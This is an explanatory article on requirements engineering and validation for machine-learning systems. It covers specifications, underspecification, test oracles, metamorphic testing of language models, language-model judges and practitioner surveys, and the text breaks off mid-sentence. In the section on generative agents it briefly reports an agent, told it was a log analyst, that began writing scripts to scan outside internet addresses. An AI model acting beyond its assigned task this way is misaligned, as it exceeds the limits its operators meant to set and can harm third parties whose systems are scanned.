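# Requirements engineering and validation for machine learning systems

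## What does it mean to validate a machine-learned component?

Requirements engineering is the branch of software and systems engineering concerned with finding out what users and other stakeholders need from a system, writing those needs down, and checking the finished system against them. Its methods developed around conventional programs, in which a programmer writes the rules that turn an input into an output. In machine learning, a training algorithm derives the rules from examples. For supervised learning, developers collect inputs paired with the answers they want, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, sometimes many millions of them) until the outputs match most of those answers. The developers hold back some of the labelled examples as a test set, and use the share the model gets right to estimate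 how well it will do on new inputs of the same kind.

Much of the appeal of this process is that nobody has to state how the model should behave. People can recognise a pedestrian at a glance, for example, but cannot write down the rule they use. Without a statement of the intended behaviour, however, an engineer has little to check the finished model against.

### Verification, validation and the "validation set"

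A requirement describes what stakeholders need to be true in the world where they use the system, for example that a car does not hit pedestrians. A specification describes the system's behaviour precisely enough for someone to check an implementation against it. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, take this distinction from the software researcher Michael Jackson and apply it to machine learning, where the requirement may be something like fairness or robustness. Developers cannot measure fairness directly, so they choose a metric or data set to stand in for it and make assumptions about which observable quantities matter. A system can therefore score well on the metric without meeting the requirement.

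Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against the real need. The usual short form comes from the American software engineer Barry Boehm, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. An engineer doing verification asks "am I building the product right?" and one doing validation asks "am I building the right product?" Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, argued that engineers are responsible for making sure that the specification is appropriate and the software useful, as well as for turning the specification into a correct program. In one of his cases, the team on an order-processing project did excellent structured programming but put too little effort into defining the top level of the system, and users got something more frustrating and error-prone than the manual procedure it replaced.

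Either kind of check needs a statement to check against. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, warned that testing is impossible without a good requirements specification, "because there is nothing to test against". He also showed how to fix a vague requirement, replacing "real-time response to status queries" with limits of 2 seconds for one type of query, 10 seconds for another and 2 minutes for a third.

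Machine-learning practitioners use the word "validation" for two other activities, and neither answers Boehm's question. A validation set is a portion of the labelled examples that developers use to compare versions of a model and to choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training itself does not adjust. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) places it inside the training step of the standard development process, before testing and deployment. Data validation means checking training or operating data against stated expectations, such as that a column of ages contains no negative numbers. Validating the system is broader. SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, reproduces an international standard under which validation builds confidence that a system can accomplish its intended use "in the intended operational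 environment". A model can outscore all its rivals on the validation set, and its data can pass every check, without anyone having examined that environment.

### Training data in place of written requirements

Banks and Ashmore (2019) argue in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* that when nobody has written detailed requirements for a learned component in a safety-related system, the training data contain them. They start from how engineers develop conventional safety software. High-level requirements state what the design must achieve. Engineers refine these into low-level requirements, often with formulae or pseudo-code, until a coder can implement them without ambiguity. Reviewers can then compare each level with the one above it.

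The chain of requirements can't be completed for a neural network, because no one can detail its exact behaviour in low-level requirements. That behaviour comes from the training data, together with the learning algorithm and the network's structure, so Banks and Ashmore propose treating the data as "an abstract form" of the low-level requirements. An argument that the software is safe then has to include an argument about the data.

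The paper's example is a fictional landing detector for a medium-sized unmanned aircraft. The system requirement is to detect landing on an unprepared strip. Many aircraft do this with a switch on the undercarriage that closes under the aircraft's weight, but here rough ground is assumed to rule the switch out. The designers instead feed a neural network vertical and horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed. The high-level software requirement is to classify these readings as in air, on approach, landing or landed.

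The next item is a collection of labelled recordings from a light aircraft landing on various surfaces in various conditions, where a conventional project might have a document giving thresholds for height and acceleration. Real landings are expensive, and few people would fly them with deliberately broken sensors, so a tool adds synthetic examples to the collection. The recordings have to define everything that the four class names leave out. For instance, the people who labelled the recordings decided where "landing" ends and "landed" begins.

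DO-178C, a safety standard for aircraft software, requires low-level requirements to have seven properties. To judge whether such data are suitable for this purpose, Banks and Ashmore translated these properties into nine areas where engineers need confidence in the data. Some properties, such as conformity with standards, carry over almost unchanged, but others take a new form. Sufficiency, for example, concerns the variety of the data as well as the quantity. If the team could record landings only in certain weather, the operator may have to restrict flights to that weather until more data are available. The synthetic examples do not solve this problem and may amplify the bias in a narrow sample.

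The data must also cover abnormal conditions, and someone has to decide which ones. The paper calls it reasonable to include a failed altimeter that reports 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing, but unreasonable to include three simultaneous failures. That decision is a requirement in the ordinary sense, although the team would express it by adding examples to the data.

Training data can fail to be self-consistent when similar inputs have different labels. Suppose the aircraft touches down very gently on a wet strip. Spurious reflections may cause the laser altimeter to read high, and the accelerometers register almost nothing, so the signals resemble those of flight although the label is "landing". More training on the same four inputs may not separate the two situations. The contradiction in the data can result from a fault in the system's design, and the team may have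 to redesign the system and add a sensor.

This argument comes from a position paper; its example is invented, and no network was trained. The paper treats the nine areas as necessary but does not claim that they are sufficient. It also partly concedes a weakness in the analogy. A reviewer can read a low-level requirement and see what it requires for any input, whereas recordings specify only the recorded cases, and the training algorithm determines what happens for inputs between them.

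In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), writing from the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO about automated driving, propose instead that the test data should serve as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. The customer and developer agree on the test data at the start, and engineers are then free to design the training data in whatever way gets the model through the test. This conflicts with ordinary practice, in which developers usually split a single collection into training and test portions. The two portions resemble each other, but how either relates to the data the system will receive in operation is unknown.

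Kuwajima and colleagues show what a deliberate specification could look like for a model that distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles. Their example first sets the mix of conditions in the test data at 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. It then requires the model to recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each by night. The figures are illustrative, but a customer could dispute them before anyone trains a model, and engineers could later compare the assumed mix with the conditions the cars encounter. The researchers acknowledge that methods for describing the assumed environment, and for deciding when test data are complete, are still lacking.

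Percentages like these would be odd targets for most conventional software. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares a program that computes taxes with a system that writes captions for photographs. A tax return is right or wrong, so a program that got it right for 98% of users would have a bug. Captions have no such standard, and people may disagree about which is best. Developers turned to machine learning, in the paper's words, "exactly because we do not have a specification". Even where each answer is clearly right or wrong, nobody expects a model to be right every time. An accuracy of 30% would be welcome for some hard problems, while 99% is unimpressive for others. On this view, engineers assess how well a model fits a purpose, not whether the model as a whole is correct.

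Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast is less sharp than the tax example suggests. Most specifications of ordinary software are informal or partial, if they exist at all. The difference is that engineers could in principle write a specification if a dispute arose. Fit is also compatible with DENSO's proposal, since a table of target rates for each driving condition is one way to define fit in advance. But someone still has to choose the purpose and the tolerable error, and a test score specifies neither. Testers also face the test oracle problem, which is how to recognise a wrong output when nothing states the right one.

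### Why a good held-out score does not settle validation

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several developers trained models to detect the disease in chest scans. Giunchiglia and colleagues, citing an earlier review, report that the developers used a widely used data set of children's scans as the control group. The models learned to distinguish adults from children, because any visible sign of age separated the controls from the Covid-19 patients. A test set held out from the same collection would have the same flaw, so a model could score well on it by recognizing age instead of disease. In a clinic for adults, such a model would be liable to mark healthy patients as infected.

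Here the data contained a requirement, in Banks and Ashmore's sense, but it was the wrong one. Someone who knew where the scans came from could have noticed the error, which could not be found by comparing the model with its own data.

Better data remove that fault, but a second one can remain. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers tend to treat such models as interchangeable, but the models may behave differently on inputs that the held-out data do not represent.

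D'Amour and colleagues tested this by repeating the same training process and changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the parameters' starting values. They then applied stress tests, which probe a model with inputs unlike those in the ordinary test set. In the main image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on held-out images was 75.9%, with a spread of only 0.11 percentage points. On some kinds of artificially corrupted images, the same 50 models varied much more in accuracy. A smaller experiment with 10 models that grade photographs of the retina gave a similar result when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

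A developer who trained and shipped one such model could not have told from the held-out score whether it was among the better or the worse ones. The random seed determined this, and although the difference might matter in use, nobody had stated a requirement about it.

This differs from the chest-scan failure, where the data favoured the wrong rule, so retraining with a new seed would probably have produced another detector of age. In an underspecified process, the data are compatible with both good and bad rules, and which one the model learns depends on chance. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* makes the same distinction, noting that behaviour in deployment can vary from one training run to the next even after developers have dealt with poorly curated data and mismatched prediction problems.

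The finding also limits the claim that training data take the place of low-level requirements. A low-level requirement is supposed to leave the coder no room for interpretation, but two networks trained on the same recorded landings might agree on every held-out landing and disagree on the wet strip. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend that developers of safety-critical systems record the random seed along with the training data. This makes a training run repeatable, but it does not mean that anyone specified the resulting behavior.

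Developers can state the missing properties and use them to choose among models with equal scores, but Roth and colleagues point out that the added measurements are also proxies, and that optimising them can damage the original task or the property they were meant to protect. Of the 74 papers in their survey that measured an additional property, 62 also tried to improve the measurement, and 59 gave no recommendation on how to use it during development.

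### Requirements known in advance

One objection to writing requirements for learned components is that if engineers can specify the exact behaviour they want, they can program it and don't need machine learning. Banks and Ashmore accept a version of this objection, and consider machine learning arguably inappropriate for safety-related uses where exact specification is possible. Taken further, the objection implies that engineers must either specify behaviour completely or rely on examples.

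Giunchiglia and colleagues reply that people often know some of the requirements before they collect any data, and that models trained in the usual way violate them. Their first case is ROAD-R, a data set of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long, that comes with 243 requirements written in propositional logic. The requirements state which of 41 labels may occur together. For example, a traffic light cannot be both red and green, and it cannot move. The creators of ROAD-R trained six video-recognition models on it. Each model gives every label a number between 0 and 1 and outputs the labels above a chosen threshold. Whatever the threshold, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one requirement. Some of the human-made training labels also broke requirements, by marking a vehicle as both approaching and moving away.

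None of those 243 rules would help a programmer find a traffic light in an image, so they could not replace the model, but they do rule out many of its outputs. The authors expect that the software controlling a real car would have to catch outputs that break the rules, and ask why developers ignore the rules when they build the component.

Their second case concerns the risk of developing diabetes. A patient's risk over ten years cannot be lower than the same patient's risk over five. Using records from UK Biobank, a large health study, they trained a separate model to predict risk over each period from one to ten years. With logistic regression and random forests, two comparatively simple methods, about 20% of patients received at least one prediction that fell as the period lengthened. With neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the figure was over 99%.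 Random forests had the fewest violations but also the lowest predictive performance at five years, so a developer choosing by that score would have discarded the most consistent method. Separately trained models unsurprisingly disagree, and they expect little direct harm from this example, but it shows that models can violate a known requirement without any sign of it in the usual measure of performance.

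The reply defeats the all-or-nothing form of the objection. A narrower form survives, because partial requirements cannot establish that a model is right. A model that labelled every traffic light red would still satisfy the requirement never to call a light both red and green. Partial requirements can, however, expose some failures early and make expert knowledge explicit. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, observe that assumptions about where a system will operate often stay implicit in the choice of training data. In three workshops with Siemens engineers, they drew out such knowledge for a detector of cooling faults in electric motors. The engineers knew that a broken fan blade causes vibration and may also reduce cooling, but that not every mechanical fault does so. From this the group derived a requirement that the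 model shall not classify cooling faults from vibration alone, and a matching requirement that the data include examples of vibration without a cooling fault. The paper reports no test of whether a model built to these requirements performs better.

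## How can a tester spot a wrong output when nothing states the right one?

Rules like ROAD-R's cannot expose a model that labels a green light red. To catch that error, a tester needs some way of knowing the light's colour. In software engineering, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the test oracle problem as distinguishing correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Researchers have spent decades automating the production of test inputs, but without an automated oracle a person still has to inspect every result.

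The problem predates modern machine learning. In the early 1980s the computer scientists Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker discussed "non-testable" programs, which people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place". An engineer who already knew how much lift a new wing would produce would not need to simulate it. Some learned models have the same problem, such as one that predicts a patient's ten-year risk of diabetes. For others the problem is milder, because a person could judge each output but not millions of them.

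Barr and colleagues compare a practical oracle with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. The practical oracle is sound if every output it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts every right output. An unsound oracle passes some wrong outputs, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. In general, no practical oracle can be both sound and complete.

### Bugs and required conditions

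The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) defines a machine-learning bug as any imperfection that causes "a discordance between the existing and the required conditions". The imperfection may be in the data, the training program or the underlying software library. To apply the definition, a tester has to know the required conditions, but usually nobody has written them down for a learned component. The survey's idealised testing process begins with requirements analysis, but the papers it collected do not cover that step.

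For correctness, Zhang and colleagues assume a function c that gives the true label of every input. If h is the model and D is now the distribution of future data, the model's correctness is the probability that the two agree:

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for x drawn from D

Nobody has the future data, so testers calculate an empirical correctness from m test examples x₁ to xₘ with labels y₁ to yₘ:

Ê(h) = (1/m) Σ I(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

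Here I equals 1 when the model's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, so Ê is the share of matches. Ê is a fair estimate of E only if the examples come from D and every label yᵢ equals the true answer c(xᵢ). The Covid-19 chest scans failed the first condition because the test images did not resemble those of patients in a clinic. For photograph captions, there is no single function c.

Of the 144 papers in the survey, about 120 dealt with supervised learning, three with unsupervised learning (which looks for patterns in unlabelled data) and one with reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards for its actions). So in 2019 researchers were mostly working on supervised learning, where the oracle problem is mildest because at least some labels are available.

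### Labels written by people

The obvious oracle is a person who writes down the right answer. Zhang and colleagues note that companies usually buy labels from outside firms, which can be expensive, and that many tasks need specialist knowledge. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that language models make the shortage of labels worse. Their failures can be rare and depend on small differences in wording, so a tester may need millions of inputs. Developers also used to collect labelled data for training and could set some aside for testing, but a team that starts from a ready-made language model often has no such data. People asked to label open-ended answers may also disagree about what counts as correct.

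Labels can also be wrong, as some of ROAD-R's were. If a share e of the test labels is wrong, a model's score can be off by up to e. A comparison between two models can be off by up to 2e, because a wrong label can count against the model that answered correctly and in favour of the one that made the same mistake as the labeller. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a model that leads by 1.5 percentage points may be the worse of the two.

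In tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, an automatic verdict of success or failure serves as the label. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes Gao and Zhou's audit of 300 completed runs from the retail tasks of the benchmark τ³-bench. In 24 runs (8%), the verdict disagreed with the recorded actions. That doesn't prove that all 24 verdicts were wrong, but 8% is more than the gap between the scores of many competing systems.

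Comparing a model's outputs with labels is verification, and the labelled examples serve as the specification. It contributes to validation only if the labellers judged by what users need and the inputs came from the setting where people will use the system.

### Metamorphic relations

A tester who doesn't know the right output may still know how a change in the input should affect the output. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu built a test method on this idea in 1998 and called it metamorphic testing. A rule linking a change in the input to its expected effect on the output is called a metamorphic relation.

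Zhang and colleagues give the example of a program that computes sines. The tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that sin(x) = sin(π − x). So the tester runs the program on both 1.3 and π − 1.3 (about 1.84) and compares the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, although the tester can't tell from the comparison which result is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to a model that steers a car from camera images. Adding artificial fog to a photograph does not change the road, so the steering angle should stay about the same, and a tester can check this without a record of the correct angle. DeepTest, a tool covered in the survey, altered images from a self-driving data set in nine ways, including fog, rain, blur and changes of brightness, and found more than 1,000 erroneous behaviours with few false alarms. Someone still has to decide how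 much the angle may change, perhaps based on how much steering varies among human drivers.

The method's weakness is that a relation can hold even when every answer is wrong. A model that always steers straight passes the fog test. A program that returns twice the correct sine satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every input. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a well-chosen relation is complete but not sound. Adding relations lets fewer wrong programs pass. For example, the squares of sin(x) and sin(π/2 − x) must add up to 1, but the doubled sine gives 4.

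A tester can also include edits that should change the answer. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* pairs a "must-hold" edit, which adds a redundant clause to a problem, with a "must-change" edit, such as reversing a comparison. Must-hold edits alone would miss a model that ignores a changed condition and repeats a memorised answer.

Testing relations can expose faults that an accuracy score can miss. In *From Principles to Practice*, researchers tested a model that interprets satellite images of farmland, using 5,000 pairs of inputs for each of four relations. One relation required the output to move in a consistent direction with NDVI, an index of vegetation. The model violated it in 47.2% of cases while scoring well on the standard measure of overlap with the labels. The researchers then added a processing step that forces outputs to obey this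 relation, and retrained the model on altered examples to address two others. The overall violation rate fell from 24.1% to 3.8%. Part of that drop is automatic because the added step enforces the NDVI relation, so passing that test is no longer evidence of what the model has learned.

Whether a metamorphic test verifies or validates a program depends on where the relation came from. *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* describes metamorphic tests as checks of properties "that users expect of a correct program". If biologists supply those properties, the tester has a partial statement of what users need. But Barr and colleagues report that testers usually infer relations by inspecting the program. A test based on such a relation may show that the program is consistent with its design without checking whether the design suits its users.

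### Comparing several implementations

Davis and Weyuker proposed testing a non-testable program against a pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that other people write independently. The tester gives both versions the same input, and if the outputs differ, at least one version is faulty. Zhang and colleagues call this cross-referencing, and differential testing is a common form of it.

Comparing the outputs of different implementations works well for testing the programs that carry out learning. Many programmers have implemented Naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours, two simple classification methods, and implementations of the same method should give the same result on the same data. Zhang and colleagues report that Alebiosu and colleagues found 16 faults by comparing 7 implementations of Naive Bayes, and 13 faults by comparing 19 implementations of k-nearest neighbours. CRADLE,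 a tool that ran 30 trained models on three deep-learning libraries, found 104 inconsistencies and 12 bugs. All of this is verification, because the tests reveal departures from the methods' published definitions. They do not show whether nearest neighbours is a sensible way to diagnose a disease.

Comparing trained models is less conclusive. DeepXplore, another tool in the survey, searches for inputs on which several networks built for the same task disagree, and it found thousands of incorrect behaviours in driving models. But networks can behave differently even when no programmer has made a mistake. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image-recognition networks did so on corrupted images, although they differed only in their random seeds. Disagreement between models shows which inputs a person should check, and researchers also use it to test whether a written specification is clear.

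Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models may share an error. Suppose a hospital compares five Covid-19 detectors of different designs, all trained on the flawed chest scans. If all five learned to recognise age instead of infection, they would all label a healthy adult as infected, and a majority vote would give the same wrong answer. A pseudo-oracle depends on independence, and models trained on the same data are only partly independent, even if their code is very different.

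### Metamorphic tests of language models

Metamorphic testing suits language models in one respect, because text is plentiful and labels are scarce. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks from a search of 1,024 papers. Most require the output to stay the same after a harmless change to the input, such as a paraphrase or a typing error.

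They implemented 36 of the relations in a tool and used it to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. The four tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text. For each task they drew 1,000 examples from an existing data set. They used simple code to make the easier changes to the text and Hermes 2 to make the harder ones, including paraphrases.

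*LLMORPH*, a companion paper by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), gives an example. GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, was given a passage stating that a cirque is the area in which a glacier forms, and was asked which geological features glaciers form. It replied "unknown", which was right because the passage did not contain the answer. When the tool inserted extra spaces into the text, the reply changed to "cirque". A tester could detect the fault by comparing the two replies, without having a labelled answer.

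Across about 560,000 tests, 18% broke the relation, with rates for single relations ranging from 0% to 80%. Because the data sets came with labels, Cho and colleagues could also check what the relations had missed:

| Result | Answer to the original input was right | Answer to the original input was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation broken | about 11% | about 10% |

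These figures are averages over relations, tasks and models, so they do not match the overall 18% exactly. They imply that when the original answer was wrong, the relation exposed a problem only about a quarter of the time (10 cases in 37). A model that misreads a passage tends to misread the paraphrase too. The true proportion may be somewhat higher, because the task of naming a relation often has several right answers and the data set accepts only one. The evidence in the method's favour is the 11% of cases where the original answer passed the labelled test and only the altered input revealed a likely fault.

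Many of the reported failures were false alarms. The researchers checked a sample of 937 by hand (the paper also gives the number as 967) and judged about 62% to be real faults. Sometimes the change had altered the meaning, as when a simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases the comparison software marked two answers as different when they meant the same thing. In the companion paper, the share of false alarms ranges from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

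Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of this. The team reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 62% of them failed in at least six of the ten runs. Terragni recommends that teams start with five to ten relations specific to their system and watch whether the failure rate rises after a change to the model or the prompt. False alarms don't undermine this comparison as long as their rate stays steady. The comparison shows whether the new version is less consistent than the old one, but the old one may have been consistently wrong.

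### Language models as judges

A tester can also ask a language model whether an output is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles for other software. They sort the studies by what a tester could cite to defend a verdict. In their example, three oracles can produce identical-looking tests for a function that should report that 1900 was not a leap year. One oracle may rely on a written description of the leap-year rule. Another may rely on what the current code returns, in which case it will accept any bug the code already has. A third may rely only on what the language model learned in training.

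In just over half of the studies, the oracle reached its verdicts without any specification. This lets it work on undocumented code, but a programmer who disputes a verdict has little to check it against. An oracle that relies on a written description verifies the program against that description. One that relies on the model's general knowledge may catch a mistake about leap years, because the rules for them are the same for everyone, but it has no information about what a particular organisation needs its software to do.

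Some systems have a language model write several versions of a program and treat the majority's answer as correct. Mughal and Bilal rank this below comparison with independently written programs because all the versions come from one source. Their ranking is a conceptual argument, and they did not measure error rates. The studies offer limited help because most judged an oracle by how closely it resembled a known one, and fewer tested whether it caught deliberately inserted faults.

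### Faults in the oracle itself

Researchers who measure how well language models judge need test items with known answers, and those items can be faulty too. Ballı (2026) describes such a case from his own work in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*. He had language models write a correct and an incorrect answer about each of 500 Turkish texts, then asked three models to pick the correct one. One judge, GLM-5.2, was right about 64% of the time, compared with 96% on a comparable English set. The gap had first appeared with 50 items and persisted with 500. When Ballı replaced the model that wrote the answers, the results seemed to confirm that the gap came from the particular pairing of writer and judge.

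A misapplied setting had created the gap. It limited the judges to five tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to reply "A" or "B", but it also applied to one of the models writing the answers and cut the incorrect answers down to fragments. Ballı found this only by reading the raw text, and the effect disappeared when he raised the limit to 300 tokens. The statistical checks had all examined the judges' choices, and a larger sample of broken items only measured the false gap more precisely.

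Ballı then built a small set in which a fixed rule produced the wrong answers by replacing the first number in a sentence. He made the replacement fail silently in 20 of 50 sentences, and a simple comparison of the two texts caught all 20. The rule is in effect a metamorphic relation for the test items. For items that a model writes freely, he recommends reading 15 to 20 from each condition before calculating anything.

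Chen found a different kind of fault in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to carry out a simulated user's request. The oracle compares the final state of a database with the state that a reference solution would produce, and looks for certain text in the agent's replies. To work out the expected state, the oracle resets the database and runs the reference solution, but it never restores the state the agent left. This does not affect the benchmark's own software, which uses the verdict and does not read the database again. Chen's software, however, scored each run after the session had ended, when the database already held the reference solution's result, so it compared that result with itself.

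Of 4,320 runs, 4,194 appeared to pass the database check. When Chen replayed the recorded actions on a clean database, 2,883 passed, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost 24 to 34 percentage points, so a different agent ranked first. Chen attributes the wrong scores to the combination of the two programs and does not claim that results from the benchmark's own software are inflated.

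Chen proposes testing an oracle, the code that judges whether an output is correct, as one would test any program, and describes eight checks. Five concern the database; for example, requesting a verdict must not change its contents. The other three use cases whose correct verdict is known: an agent that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an accepted alternative spelling of a required reply must also pass. When Chen inserted seven kinds of defect into oracles, the checks detected every kind and 54 of 57 variants, with no false alarms on the repaired oracle. The method did not transfer to a second benchmark, which had been built differently.

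Even the repaired oracle checks only whether an agent reached the database state that the oracle's designers expected. It could fail an agent that met the user's request in an acceptable but unforeseen way, and it would pass an agent that reached the expected state even if real customers wanted something else.

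## Which requirements can be written down, and who writes them?

In conventional projects, finding out what customers want is the requirements engineer's job. To learn who does it when software learns from data, Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed four data scientists, the specialists who prepare data, train models and evaluate the results. Vogelsang and Borg argued that data scientists were making most of the decisions, including which measure a model should optimise and which data to leave out, although these decisions depend on knowledge of the business and its customers.

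Two of the four interviewees were researchers with three or four years' experience. The third had worked with data for more than 20 years, most recently on systems for cars, and the fourth built credit-risk applications. Vogelsang conducted and recorded all the interviews, each about an hour long. Each author then labelled the statements in two of the transcripts by theme, and the other author checked the labels. Some themes were set in advance, and others emerged from the text.

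Vogelsang and Borg call their study a first step. They conducted four interviews, which can show that a problem occurs but not how often. They included no customers or requirements engineers, and many of the recommendations are their own conclusions, not the interviewees'.

### Targets, explanations and legal limits

One interviewee considered a model's predictive power a functional requirement, meaning a statement of what the system must do, but added that customers don't understand the measures. This matters because measures such as accuracy can mislead. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 records in a data set contain errors. A classifier that never reports an error is useless, but it is 90% accurate because it is right about the other 900 records. The interviewee who gave this example preferred recall, the share of real errors that the classifier finds, which here is zero. Recall can mislead too,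 since a classifier that reports an error in every record scores 100%.

Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are right, and how good a given precision is depends on how common the target is. Another interviewee described a model that looks for women between 20 and 40, who make up 15% of a population. If the model's precision is 60%, then:

lift = precision / base rate = 0.60 / 0.15 = 4

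People the model picks are four times as likely to belong to the group as people picked at random. If the group made up half the population, the same 60% precision would give a lift of only 1.2. Lift also doesn't measure how many members of the group the model misses. If the model picked 100 people from a population of 1,000, it would find 60 of the 150 women in the group and miss 90. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious it is to miss someone compared with wrongly choosing someone, and Vogelsang and Borg want requirements engineers to settle this with the customer before anyone sets a target.

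Explainability can conflict with targets for predictive power. The interviewee in finance often restricted models so that people could see how inputs related to outputs, and customers usually preferred these models even though they predicted less well. Vogelsang and Borg observe that researchers had studied how to explain a model's decisions but not which decisions need explaining, a question for users to answer.

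Their next kind of requirement is freedom from discrimination, which they define as using only distinctions that society and the law accept. Every classifier discriminates in the literal sense of telling cases apart, so the requirement has to list the protected characteristics, which depend on the use. For example, gender may be essential to a medical model but unacceptable in an insurance model. One interviewee noted that tools can balance a model's treatment of groups, but only if someone specifies in advance which attributes to balance.

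Legal requirements can also clash with how data scientists work. European data protection law requires people's consent to specified uses of their data. An interviewee might expect to need 20 of 100 features without knowing which 20, so they would ask for consent to use all 100. The legal department would then object that the project was collecting 80 features it did not use.

Vogelsang and Borg assign this work to the usual activities of requirements engineering. During elicitation, when engineers find out what stakeholders need, they should also look for more sources of data and consult data scientists and lawyers. During analysis, they agree on performance measures with the customer and decide what counts as an outlier. The specification records the numerical targets, the protected characteristics, the decisions that need explaining, the legal limits and the requirements on data. It should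 separate performance on the training data, which the team can check as soon as training ends, from performance in operation, which the team can't confirm until the system is in use. Verification and validation continue after release and include checking that the training data match reality and are free of unwanted bias.

### Can anyone write requirements for data?

The interviewee with 20 years' experience had seen models fail because a client's managers also used the data to monitor and control the people who reported it, so those people entered whatever the incentive system rewarded. The resulting models seemed to perform well during development but were useless in operation. As with the Covid-19 chest scans, held-out records would have had the same fault.

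Yet this interviewee thought that data scientists could not usefully specify requirements on data: "You could try, but it won't help." On this view, data scientists take the data as given and make the most of them. Vogelsang and Borg disagree and argue that training data need specified and validated requirements, just as code does.

A written requirement can give a team grounds to reject old records or collect new ones, though the interviewee is right that it cannot add missing cases or correct false entries. A rule that nobody may use the data to judge the people who enter them would have excluded the client's records before training began. The interviewee in finance already worked under this kind of requirement, since the team had to use at least five years of data when predicting loan losses.

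### Who does the work in practice

Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) estimated how common these arrangements were in a larger survey, *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*. They collected 188 complete responses from practitioners in 25 countries between January and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Asked who handled requirements in their organisation, about 56% named project leaders, 55% data scientists and 11% requirements engineers. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) Interactive notebooks, which mix code, results and text, were the most common place to record requirements, at 37%. User stories, short descriptions of what a user wants to do, came next at 36%, a difference well within sampling error. Almost 17% said that nobody documented the requirements.

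When asked what was hardest, 67% of respondents chose managing customers' expectations and 57% chose aligning requirements with data. The researchers recruited respondents through partner companies and social media, so the percentages may not represent the industry as a whole. The results still support Vogelsang and Borg's impression that data scientists were doing much of the requirements work.

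*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Its main finding is that teams discover requirements in a loop instead of fixing them at the start. A team decides roughly what the agent is for, builds a version, watches how it behaves, and revises the requirements. Over several rounds the requirements turn into criteria for judging behaviour, such as a set of test cases that the agent must pass.

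Teams discover many of the new requirements through failures. One team had told an agent that it was an "analyst" of computer logs, and the agent began writing scripts to scan outside internet addresses, which nobody had thought to forbid. A participant proposed rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model. In many projects the system prompt is the main requirements document, although participants disagreed about whether writing it counts as setting requirements or as programming.

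A team that follows this loop writes its acceptance criteria after seeing what the agent does, so it may settle for what the agent can do. It also learns only from failures that its tests happen to provoke. Participants said that the client usually has the final say, which is some protection if the client knows what to look for. The loop is not inevitable, since one participant on a small, well-defined project wrote a simple specification at the start that proved almost right. Cannavale and colleagues relied on what people told them and did not examine prompts or test suites, so they cannot say whether teams that follow the loop build better agents.

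In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) make learning from failure a deliberate method. Their framework links requirements on the data, the model and the whole system, and uses failures to prompt a search for alternative requirements. They demonstrate it on an autonomous driving example.

### Measuring what people can see

For some tasks, engineers can derive a requirement by measuring people's performance. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) starts from the principle that a change to an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect a vision model's either. This addresses how much fog or frost a tester may add before a changed answer is excusable, a question that metamorphic testing leaves open.

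They first needed a scale for visible change. They used a standard measure of image quality called visual information fidelity, or VIF, which equals 1 when the altered image looks as good as the original and falls towards 0 as it degrades. The visual change is then
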